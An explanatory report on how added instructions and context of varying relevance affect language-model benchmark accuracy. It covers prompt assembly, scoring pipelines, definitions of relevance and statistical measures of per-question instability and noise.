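# How the relevance of added instructions and context changes language-model benchmark scores

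## How a prompt is assembled and how a benchmark is scored

A language model takes in text and produces more text, and researchers usually measure one by giving it a fixed set of questions and counting the right answers. One such question is how many clips Natalia sells altogether if she sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. A researcher can give the model this question alone or put it below a page of customer-service rules, such as greeting the customer by name, never promising a delivery date, and passing refunds above 50 dollars to a supervisor. The correct answer is 72 in both cases, but the model may get it right in one and wrong in the other. This report is about that difference, which matters because most published scores come from questions with little or no added text, while models in practical use almost never receive questions that way.

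### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens. A token may be a single character, a piece of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. By that rule, the clip question, which has 31 words in its original wording, is roughly 40 tokens, and a 500-word page of rules is nearly 700. These are estimates, because different models split text differently. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude models, compared with OpenAI's figure of four.

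The user message holds what the person asks, and the system prompt holds instructions that a developer places before it. The customer-service rules would normally go in the system prompt. Software called a chat template then joins the messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used library of open models, gives an example in which the system prompt asks for the style of a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template writes a marker for the system role, the pirate instruction, a marker for the user role and the question, with an end mark after each message, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the sequence from there, one token at a time. In the example, the reply is in pirate dialect but still says that humans can't eat helicopters, which is what a developer would hope for.

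The model processes the question together with the rest of the prompt. Most current language models use the transformer architecture, in which the computation for one token can draw on the other tokens in the sequence through an operation called attention. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* counts n² pairwise relationships for n tokens. (Models that write from left to right use about half of these, since each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The answer comes last, though, so it can draw on every token of the rules.) By that count, the 40 tokens of the clip question form 1,600 pairs. Adding 700 tokens of rules above them raises the total to 547,600, and all but the original 1,600 involve the rules. Training has shaped how much weight the model gives to each pair, and it may give the refund rule almost none. But no software removes the rule beforehand, so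 ignoring it is part of the model's task.

The system prompt carries more authority than the user message, and this too comes from training. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" with the model provider's rules at the top, the application developer's instructions below them and the user's requests and preferences at the bottom. If a system prompt forbids content about real public figures and a user wants a homework essay on Taylor Swift, the model should decline. The stack is for settling conflicts, so it doesn't help with the clips, where the rules are irrelevant to the question and don't conflict with it.

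The context window limits the total length of this text, including the reply. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the count covers the system prompt, every message, documents, tool definitions, tool results and the model's reasoning. A recent Claude model's window holds up to a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. A page of rules fills less than a thousandth of that, so exceeding the limit cannot explain a wrong answer about the clips.

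### What a deployed model receives besides the question

In the customer-service example one developer wrote one page. Products add more than that, and from more places.

Anthropic's chat apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API, the programming interface that most benchmark runs use. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 with the previous one. The newer prompt includes rules on song lyrics, drawing copyrighted characters, illegal drugs and keeping replies short. When someone types the clip question into the app, the model receives all of these rules before the question. The full prompt also contains more than the published text. When Willison asked the model about a rule he could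 not find in the published prompt, its reply described further blocks on memory, past chats, web search, citations and file creation. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence by itself, but Anthropic confirms that it publishes only one version of the core prompt and that chats with web search turned on use others.

Material about the user comes next. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing preferences that the user writes down), stored files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The system, not the user, selects what seems likely to improve the reply, and OpenAI says information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". A wrong selection can place irrelevant information in the prompt, such as the user's dietary preferences before an arithmetic question.

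Retrieved documents raise the same problem on a larger scale. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages that match the user's question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can use facts it did not learn in training. Anthropic says the method works only as well as the passages it finds. A search for a company's returns policy may find the right paragraph, last year's version of it and a press release that contains the same words.

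Models that act as agents, carrying out a task over many steps, also need tools, such as a web search or a command that runs code. Descriptions of the tools go into the model's prompt, and so does whatever the tools return. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with the coding agent Claude Code. The session begins with a system prompt of 4,200 tokens that the user never sees, plus 680 tokens of the model's notes from previous sessions, 280 on the computer and the working folder, and 120 listing the names of available tools. Together these make 5,280 tokens before the user types anything, about 130 times the length of the clip question.

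Finally, the prompt includes the conversation itself, because the model receives each new message together with all the earlier messages and replies. If someone asks for a recipe, then for a translation, and then about the clips, the model ends up with all three requests and the first two answers. On newer Claude models, the reasoning behind those answers also stays in the context window by default.

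### From questions to a score

A benchmark has none of this around it. It consists of fixed questions and an answer key, and anyone who puts the same questions to two models can compare the results. Five benchmarks come up repeatedly in research on added text:

- GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each with two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released it and set 1,000 of the problems aside for testing. The clip question comes from the training portion, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses it as its sample.
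- MMLU-Pro has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, from law to physics. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, built it as a harder successor to the older MMLU, and gave most questions ten options instead of four.
- GPQA, short for Google-Proof Q&A, has 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote in biology, physics and chemistry, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). Many evaluators use a subset of 198, GPQA Diamond.
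- SimpleQA asks short factual questions, each with a single correct answer.
- Humanity's Last Exam collects very hard questions from specialists across many academic fields. Some are multiple choice and others need a short written answer.

Someone has to design several steps between a benchmark question and its score. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models from the company Liquid AI, describes these steps for MMLU-Pro. The prompt template, the fixed wording that surrounds every question, starts with a system prompt that introduces multiple-choice questions on a given subject and instructs the model to think step by step and finish with "The answer is (X)". Five worked examples follow, laid out as a conversation. The model then writes up to 8,192 tokens, and a program extracts the answer by searching the reply for a letter. It checks the beginnings of the last five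 lines, then looks for the phrase "answer is" with a letter in brackets, and continues through other patterns, ending with any letter followed by a delimiter. Finally, it compares the letter with the answer key.

Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of questions, usually given as a percentage. A single question changes the score by half a percentage point on GPQA Diamond, while the same change on MMLU-Pro takes about sixty questions.

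Answer extraction can turn a difference in the form of a reply into a difference in score. Wang and colleagues search for "answer is" and a letter, try a second pattern if the first fails, and otherwise choose an option at random. With ten options, that guess is right one time in ten. If a system prompt requires every reply to end with a warm personal sentence, the model may drop the prescribed answer formula. It can then lose the mark even if it worked out the correct option. An experimenter who sees accuracy fall after adding text has to check for extraction failures before concluding that the text disturbed the reasoning.

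Nor do evaluators agree on the template. The research group Epoch AI compared how four popular software libraries put GPQA Diamond to a model:

| Library | What the template asks for | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Step-by-step thinking | None | 0.0 for models behind an API |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line with the letter | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
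| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | The letter of the final answer | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | A last line with the letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

So the model rarely receives a benchmark question entirely on its own. Chat models also take input with role markers, and lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* has a setting that wraps each benchmark question in them. A fair comparison keeps the template and role markers the same with and without the added text. The baseline, meaning the model's result with nothing added, is measured with the benchmark's own template in place, and the customer-service rules are then added to that prompt.

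Some answers are not a single letter. For GSM8K, the program compares the final number with the correct answer. For SimpleQA, where the reply might be a name or a date in any of several forms, a second language model extracts and grades the answer, according to Epoch AI, so the score depends partly on the grader.

### Why a repeated run can give a different answer

At each step a model computes a score for every token that could come next, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* the temperature, the token's probability is

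*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose that only two are in play at the end of the clip problem, "72" and "96", and that the score of "72" is higher by 2. At a temperature of 1 the model gives the right answer 88% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 98% of the time. As the temperature approaches 0 the highest score always wins, and evaluators call this greedy decoding; the *LFM2 Technical Report* uses it. A draw early in a long reply can matter as much as the last one, since each new token joins the sequence from which the model computes the next.

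Setting the temperature to 0 does not completely remove the problem. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs across calls to its API. Some current models don't allow the setting at all. For example, AWS states in *Claude Fable 5.1* that the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. Evaluators therefore repeat the run and average the scores, and Epoch AI says 8 to 32 runs are usual for a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond. Suppose a model answers the bare question about Natalia's clips correctly once, then gets it wrong once when the rules are placed above it. This is very little evidence that the rules caused the error, because asking the bare question twice might have given the same results.

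Another setting determines how much the model writes before it answers. The model can answer immediately or reason first. Templates for older chat models had to include an instruction to reason, which is why so many contain "think step by step". Reasoning models do this without being asked, producing anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before the visible reply, according to OpenAI. These tokens occupy the context window like any other text. If the reasoning discusses the refund rule, the final answer depends on that discussion as well as on the prompt.

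Developers choose how much a model reasons through a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though not every model accepts every level. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject "none", and according to AWS, reasoning cannot be switched off on Claude Fable 5.1. An experiment that compares answering immediately with reasoning first therefore needs an older model or a newer one that still allows both.

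## What makes added text relevant, mixed or irrelevant

The customer-service rules are plainly irrelevant to the question about Natalia's clips. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a developer's instruction to answer in bullet points, or a search result on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer. Researchers need a definition that settles such cases before they can compare results, but they have not all chosen the same one.

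### The removal test

Added text is irrelevant to a question if removing it changes neither the correct answer nor the evidence or method available for reaching it. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a test set based on the first condition, that the correct answer stays the same. It adds irrelevant sentences, one at a time, to 100 problems from GSM8K. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence states that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. A reader could use it to work out the father's age, but Jessica is 24 with or without it. The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences did not affect the solutions.

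In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), irrelevant text changes neither the answer nor the correct steps for reaching it. The paper represents each arithmetic problem as a graph whose links show which quantities depend on which, and takes the irrelevant quantities from parts of the graph that the solution never uses.

Whether added text is relevant depends on the question, not on how the model responds. The rule about refunds above 50 dollars is irrelevant to the clips, but it decides the answer when a customer wants 60 dollars back. If researchers counted text as irrelevant only when the model's answer stayed the same, they could never find that irrelevant text does harm.

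*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) uses a broader definition, under which context is irrelevant whenever the answer does not follow from it. Suppose the question is which city the basketball player Julius Erving was born in. A passage that places his childhood in New York State doesn't establish the city, so it would count as irrelevant under this definition. It is relevant by the removal test, because removing it would take away evidence that narrows the possible cities.

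### False, conflicting and redundant text

The sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich" isn't irrelevant to a question about Germany's capital, because it supports a wrong answer even though the correct answer is still Berlin. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, even class such text as relevant, because they count anything that leads to an exact answer, whether right or wrong. False text also complicates scoring. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* treats the false answer as correct when the context supports it, which rewards a model for following the document, while a benchmark that scores against real-world facts would mark the same answer wrong.

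Conflicting text gives guidance incompatible with the task. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) tested skills, which are reusable files of guidance for one type of work. One task told the model to fill in missing ages with the median, but the skill recommended forward-fill, which copies the value from the row above. The model followed the skill and failed the task. The skill was not irrelevant, because it addressed the right subject and might have been good advice elsewhere.

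Redundant text repeats what the question already contains or the model already knows, such as "half of 48 is 24" above the clip question. It can seem irrelevant under the removal test, because removing it takes away nothing that the model lacks. Unlike irrelevant text, though, it would help if the question or the model did not already supply the information. Whether text is redundant therefore depends partly on the model. The models in Huang's experiment passed 97.6% of the reporting tasks without any skill, so even a good skill could add little.

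### Five classes of context

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use a five-class division from earlier research. In their example, the model has to complete the sentence "The capital of Germany is".

| Class | Text placed before the sentence | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | The correct answer |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | A competing, false answer |
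| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | The same relation for another country |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | A sensible statement from an unrelated field |
| Random | "Calculator." | A word that states nothing |

Random text counts as irrelevant by the removal test, but researchers keep it separate from meaningful irrelevant text to find out whether a model reacts to the meaning of the extra text or only to its presence.

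The boundaries between these categories vary from paper to paper. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) pairs the question of what color mangoes are on the inside with four kinds of context. The related context is that bananas are white on the inside, the irrelevant context is that the capital of Canada is Ottawa, and the random context is the word "Promotion". The counterfactual context is that bananas are green on the inside. Because this false statement is about a different fruit, it suggests a wrong answer only by analogy, whereas the Munich sentence states one outright.

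"Related" is the most confusing of the five terms because researchers use it in two senses. In one sense, related text has the same form as the question, as with the sentences about France and Germany. The sentence about France gives no evidence about Berlin, but it shows the model what kind of completion to produce, and Kukreja and colleagues found that it raised the model's internal score for the right answer. In the other sense, related text is on the same topic as the question but does not contain the answer. For the question about Erving's birthplace, Wu and colleagues wrote a passage about a memorable game he played in Baltimore, but the passage gives no evidence of where he was born. Passages like this misled the models they tested, which are now old, more often than passages on unrelated subjects did.

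The Baltimore passage fits none of Kukreja and colleagues' five classes. It doesn't count as irrelevant, because it shares a subject with the question. Wu and colleagues' "unrelated" passage is about another man, C. J. Bonaparte, and his home city. They chose it from material on the same relation, place of birth, so it is close to what Kukreja and colleagues call related.

Other papers use different names for on-topic text that doesn't contain the answer. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) calls it "supportive noise", *NOVA* (2026) calls it "relevant noise", and *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* calls it "hard" irrelevant context. *StabilityBench* (2026) adds such text deliberately, on the grounds that real users are more likely to bring in loosely related remarks than random ones. Such text is irrelevant under the removal test if it gives no help at all, but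 readers comparing two studies of "irrelevant context" should check whether each used on-topic or unrelated text.

### Facts and instructions

Unlike an irrelevant fact, an irrelevant instruction calls for some action, so a model cannot ignore it without leaving something undone. In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) gave robot-controlling models commands such as finding an orange and moving it to the sink. They added either a fact, such as that a cup is a container for liquids, or a second command that the robot could not carry out, such as baking a pie. In one simulator, the model LLARP completed 98.3% of the plain tasks, 89.8% with an added fact and 57.8% with an added command. In another simulator, with other models, scores with added facts and added commands always differed by less than ten points, so the large gap may be peculiar to LLARP or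 its tasks.

An instruction can be unrelated to the subject of a question and still apply to the reply. Suppose a developer places three rules above the clip question:

- "Pass refunds above 50 dollars to a supervisor" does not apply, because nobody wants a refund.
- "Greet the customer by name" applies to every reply, but the answer is still 72.
- "Give all quantities in dozens" applies and changes the correct answer to 6 dozen.

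Neither the refund rule nor the greeting rule affects the answer, but the model should still follow the greeting rule. The rule about dozens requires a new answer key, because a grading program that looks for 72 would mark "6 dozen" wrong.

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, define relevance by whether an instruction applies. They tested user preferences that should not change the correct answer, and counted a preference for concise replies as relevant and one for vegan skincare as irrelevant. By the removal test, the preference for concise replies is also irrelevant to the answer. Some of the other preferences they counted as relevant, such as one for step-by-step explanations, might help a model find the answer.

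### Hard cases

On a multiple-choice test, an instruction to answer in bullet points is irrelevant to the answer because it neither changes the correct option nor helps the model choose it. But it applies to the format of the reply, and it can lower the score if the scoring program no longer finds a letter. Of the 12 models that Okite and colleagues checked for this problem, 8 failed to give a readable letter at least 40% more often when the prompt included a user preference. The researchers used a second model to match such replies to an option, so a missing letter did not automatically count as wrong.

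A persona is an instruction to take on a role. Telling a model that it is an expert in contract law doesn't help it answer a chemistry question, so the persona is normally irrelevant. It can become relevant if the question is ambiguous, for example if it uses the word "consideration", which has a special meaning in contract law. Neumann and colleagues surveyed research on system-level instructions and found reports that personas raised accuracy, reports that they had no effect, and work that named them as a possible cause of losses.

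Some rules apply to only some of the questions. A rule to convert all lengths to meters before calculating might help with one question in twenty and be irrelevant to the rest, so a researcher has to score the two groups separately. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the rule corrects the model's answers to all five questions it applies to but causes errors on five others that the model had answered correctly. Overall accuracy stays the same, which hides both effects.

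A rule may not apply to a request even when both concern the same subject. For *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stay the same but the preference suits only one of the two. In one pair, someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. Hand-poured coffee is the right advice if the customer has enough credit for it, but not if the credit covers only the self-serve urn. In the second case, Claude Opus 5 told the customer to skip the urn and go to another shop. When eight models wrote their own replies, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs. People did better than models in the simplest setting of *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), correctly ignoring irrelevant preferences 86% of the time, compared with 6% to 38% for models.

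A worked example of a different problem is relevant if its method carries over. Suppose Tom reads 30 pages on Monday and half as many on Tuesday, 45 in all. The same method solves the clip problem, although Tom's numbers are irrelevant to it. A worked example on the area of a triangle would not show that method. Either example also puts a number in the prompt that is wrong for the clip problem, and a model may copy it. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) examines prompts in which a model reads several attempted solutions before writing its own. A control replaced those attempts with solutions to other problems. Of the 192 wrong answers in the control, 104 matched an answer from one of the unrelated solutions.

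### The three-condition experiment

Researchers can measure how much relevance matters by asking a model the same questions with relevant, mixed, irrelevant and no added text. Okite and colleagues did this with about 7,200 multiple-choice questions, using preferences as the added text. The relevant condition had one relevant preference, the irrelevant condition had five irrelevant ones, and the mixed condition had the same five with a relevant preference inserted in third place. Of the questions that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, answered correctly with no preference, it got 5.6% wrong with the relevant preference, 6.9% with the mixed preferences and 5.5% with the irrelevant ones.

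These differences are small and hard to interpret. The mixed prompt had six preferences and the relevant prompt had one, so the extra 1.3 points could come from irrelevant content or just from more text. The irrelevant preferences also include one for self-paced learning and one against it. The measure leaves out answers that changed from wrong to right, so it cannot show whether any condition helped.

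A cleaner design varies only the content of the added text. The questions must stay the same, since a harder set would lower accuracy by itself. The text must also stay in the same position. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), moving a task instruction away from the sentence to be classified lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 percentage points. The same move changed scores on two reasoning benchmarks by at most about 6 points.

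Experiments need a separate control for length, usually neutral text as long as the text being tested. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words between the system prompt and the question. These were random strings of three to eight letters, excluding common English words. Matching the total length may not be enough, because the question can still start at a different point in each prompt. *RoutePrism* (2026), which compares ways of assembling an agent's memory, adds padding at both ends so that every prompt has the same total length and the question starts at the same point.

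The output format a prompt specifies can also affect how much added text lowers accuracy. In *The Powerless Noise* (2026), adding 14 documents to the prompt lowered the accuracy of the old model Llama 2 from 81.3% to 78.9% under one wording of the task. Under another wording, which also specified what to return when evidence was missing, accuracy fell about twice as much, from 77.3% to 72.3%. The way a prompt introduces the text can matter too. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that models answering questions about images usually changed more answers when the prompt presented the same irrelevant text as possibly related to the image.

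Almost any prompt could be called "mixed", so a researcher has to specify the share of relevant items and their order. Shamay (2026), in *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, gave models ten workplace communications at a time, of which ten, eight, five, three or one were relevant. When five were relevant, Shamay also varied their position, putting them at the start, in the middle, at the end or scattered among the rest. Shamay kept the number of items constant by replacing relevant items with irrelevant ones, which removed evidence. Okite and colleagues instead added irrelevant preferences to a relevant one, so the prompt grew longer without losing evidence.

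Shamay's results also show how much relevance depends on the task. The models had to rate each item's importance from 0 to 3. On the relevant items, their agreement with Shamay's own ratings rose from 0.584 when all ten items were relevant to 0.661 when five were. Shamay suggests that the unimportant items gave the models examples of what to rate low. If so, they supplied part of the method and were not strictly irrelevant. All the material came from one person's working week, so the effect may not hold elsewhere.

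### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions five times and its scores are exact. Every added text has the same length and position, and half of the mixed text is relevant.

| Condition | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, nothing added | 80% | |
| Relevant text | 84% | +4 |
| Mixed text | 82% | +2 |
| Irrelevant text | 79% | −1 |
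| Length-matched control | 79% | −1 |

The gap between relevant and irrelevant text is five points, and the baseline divides it into two parts:

84 − 79 = (84 − 80) + (80 − 79) = 4 + 1

The relevant text raises the score by four points, and the irrelevant text lowers it by one. Neutral text of the same length also lowers the score by one point, so the content of the irrelevant text did no damage beyond its length. The relevant text is just as long, so if its length also lowers the score by a point, its content raises the score by five, for a net gain of four. The mixed score is close to 81.5, the midpoint between the relevant and irrelevant scores, as one would expect if each half of the text contributed its share.

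Without the baseline, it would be unclear whether the relevant text raised the model's score from 79 to 84 or the irrelevant text lowered it from 84 to 79. Without the control, a developer might spend time rewriting the irrelevant text when only shortening it would help.

Huang ran this comparison, without a mixed condition, on 56 data-science tasks and nine model configurations. The irrelevant text was a skill about setting up office supplies, within 1% of the relevant skill's length in tokens. Models passed 68.3% of the tasks with no skill, 67.5% with the relevant skill and 66.9% with the office-supplies skill. Both skills scored below the baseline, so comparing only the two would have made the relevant one look helpful by 0.6 points. Because the office-supplies skill was both the irrelevant text and the length control, the experiment could not have separated harm caused by content from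 harm caused by length. The differences are also small enough to be chance. The 95% interval for the change from no skill to the office-supplies skill runs from a drop of 3.4 points to a gain of 0.6.

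## Average change, changed answers and noise

In the invented example, irrelevant text lowered accuracy by one point. On a 500-question test, that could mean that five answers went from right to wrong and nothing else changed, or that 30 went from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. The second case has eleven times as many changed answers for the same drop in score. Some of those changes might also have happened without the text, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs.

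### Measuring change question by question

A prediction flip is a question whose answer turns from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when a researcher adds context. Counting flips is enough if the model answers each question once per condition. If it answers several times, the researcher compares shares of correct answers. Where *s*ᵢ is that share for question *i*, the per-question change is

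Δᵢ = *s*ᵢ(with context) − *s*ᵢ(baseline)

Suppose a model gets the clip question right in 18 of 20 runs on its own, and in 13 of 20 runs below the customer-service rules. Its change on that question is 0.65 − 0.90 = −0.25. Three measures then summarize the changes over all *N* questions:

average change = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Δᵢ

INS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

WTD = −(1/*m*) Σ Δᵢ, summed over the *m* questions with the lowest Δᵢ

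The average change is the difference between two scores. INS (instability) ignores the sign of each change, so gains and losses add up instead of canceling. WTD (worst-tail degradation) is the average loss among the worst-affected questions, usually the worst 10%, which makes *m* a tenth of *N*.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions once without added context and once with it. Without the context, it gets 400 right. With the context, 25 answers change from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right.

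| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | (25 − 25) / 500 | 0 |
| INS | (25 + 25) / 500 | 10% |
| WTD, worst 10% | 25 / 50 | 50% |

The worst 10% consists of 50 questions. With the added text, the model went from right to wrong on 25 of them. The other 25 didn't change, and are included only because no more questions got worse. A developer who compares the averages sees 80% both times, but a user who asks one of the 25 questions that got worse gets a wrong answer where the model would have been right without the added text.

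### How much a one-point shift proves

The model answers the same questions in both conditions, so a researcher can use a paired comparison, which calculates the uncertainty from the change on each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains the advantage with exams. If A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scores 60% on last year's, B may just have had easier questions. The same gap is better evidence that B is stronger if both took the same exam.

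Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference, which in the notation above is

SE = √(Var(Δ) / *N*)

In the example, the scores on 50 of the 500 questions changed by 1 or −1 and the mean change is 0, so the variance is 50/500, or 0.1. The standard error of the mean change is √(0.1/500) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to +2.8 points. If the two scores of 80% had come from separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error would have been 2.5 points.

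Suppose instead that 28 questions turn wrong and 23 turn right. Accuracy falls by five questions, or one point, and the 95% interval runs from −3.8 to +1.8. A shift of at least this size would turn up about half the time even if the context had no effect on average. Miller also gives a formula for how many questions an experiment needs. To detect a true one-point shift 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and the same variance of 0.1, it needs

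*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 7,800

With this many flips, reliably detecting a one-point shift would take about two thirds as many questions as MMLU-Pro has, or almost 40 times as many as GPQA Diamond has. Miller advises that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions, which would be enough to reliably detect a shift of 2.8 points but not a shift of one point.

Repeating the run helps with part of the problem. Wang separates data noise, which comes from having drawn these questions and not others like them, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. If the model answers each question *K* times per condition, then

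Var(Δ) = data variance + prediction variance / *K*

so repetition reduces only the second part. That part is often the larger one: in Wang's comparisons between models, prediction noise usually exceeded data noise. One comparison followed two training runs on 500 coding problems. With one answer per problem, the better run led by 1.7 standard errors, which falls short of the usual threshold of 1.96. After averaging over five successive saved copies of each model, it led by 3.5.

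### Could the flips be only noise?

Noise affects INS and WTD more than the average change. Random rises and falls tend to cancel in an average, but INS counts all of them as change, and WTD picks out the questions where chance lowered the score most. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, with or without added context. With one run per condition, the two outcomes differ half the time. Even with 20 runs per condition, the two shares of correct answers differ by about 12 or 13 points on average, although the context has no effect.

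Real reruns can produce as many flips as the worked example. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that write code for web projects, reports two runs of the same model at a temperature of 0 whose setups differed only after the first attempt. On that attempt, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other, slightly more than the 10% in the example.

Other tasks are much steadier. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 short tool-calling tasks ten times each at a temperature of 0. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks ever changed outcome, depending on the model. Researchers therefore can't apply a noise figure from one model and task to another. They have to measure the noise floor, the change that random sampling would produce if the added context had no effect, in each experiment.

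### Ten thousand tokens of made-up words

In *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words before benchmark questions. They used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, plus 190 from GPQA Diamond. Eight models answered every question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them. The researchers prompted the models for an answer and a brief explanation, and another language model graded the replies.

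Average scores usually changed little. GPT-5.5's score changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. Exceptions included Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, which scored 8.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond with the pseudo-words than without them.

The researchers estimated the noise floor with a bootstrap, which builds many artificial datasets from the real one. They constructed 1,000 experiments in which the context had no effect, measured the INS and WTD that arose anyway, and subtracted these from the observed values. On MMLU-Pro, noise accounted for 10.6 points of GPT-5.5's uncorrected WTD of 20.6%. If the estimated floor is right, the corrected values understate the real change, because noise sometimes offsets a real change and so adds less to the total than it would by itself.

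A second method avoids the subtraction. Using the same answers to choose the worst questions and to measure their loss exaggerates the loss, because some questions rank among the worst only by chance. The researchers therefore split each model's 20 baseline runs and 20 context runs into halves. They used one half to identify the worst 10% of questions and the other to measure how much accuracy those questions had lost. If the losses were due only to chance, they would disappear in the half used for measurement. The researchers then swapped the halves and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

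On MMLU-Pro the two methods gave similar results (all figures are percentages):

| Model | INS, corrected | WTD, observed | WTD noise floor | WTD, corrected | WTD, split-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-3 | 8.4 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.4 | 35.2 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3 | 30.7 | 11.0 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 5.9 | 25.8 | 8.2 | 17.6 | 20.6 |
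| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.8 | 29.9 | 14.0 | 15.9 | 20.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7 | 27.8 | 12.5 | 15.3 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |

The highest corrected values came from GPQA Diamond, where INS reached 13.6% for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and WTD reached 53.2% for Mistral-Large-3. The WTD figure means that on the 19 questions where the pseudo-words reduced Mistral-Large-3's accuracy most, it fell by an average of 53 points more than noise would explain. Effects on Humanity's Last Exam were often small, partly because some models had low baseline accuracy, such as GPT-4.1 at only 3.8%.

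The split-sample WTD and its 95% interval were above zero for all eight models on all four benchmarks, though some intervals only barely excluded zero. For gpt-oss-120b on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the interval ran from 0.4% to 7.6%.

A third check was whether the same questions were affected across runs. The researchers correlated the per-question changes in one half of a model's runs with those in the other half. Random variation between runs would give a correlation near 0, but the average on MMLU-Pro was 0.73. This is strong evidence that the pseudo-words affected particular questions.

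The checks require many runs. The whole experiment needed about 540,000 answers, half of them to prompts with 10,000 extra tokens, and the worst tenth of GPQA Diamond was still only 19 questions. Estimating the average change takes far fewer runs, which helps explain why most studies of added text report only that.

Harmless changes to a prompt's wording can also affect answers beyond sampling noise, though rewording a question isn't the same as adding irrelevant text. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampled five answers per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the disagreement was 17.2% between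 wordings and 6.6% between repeats.

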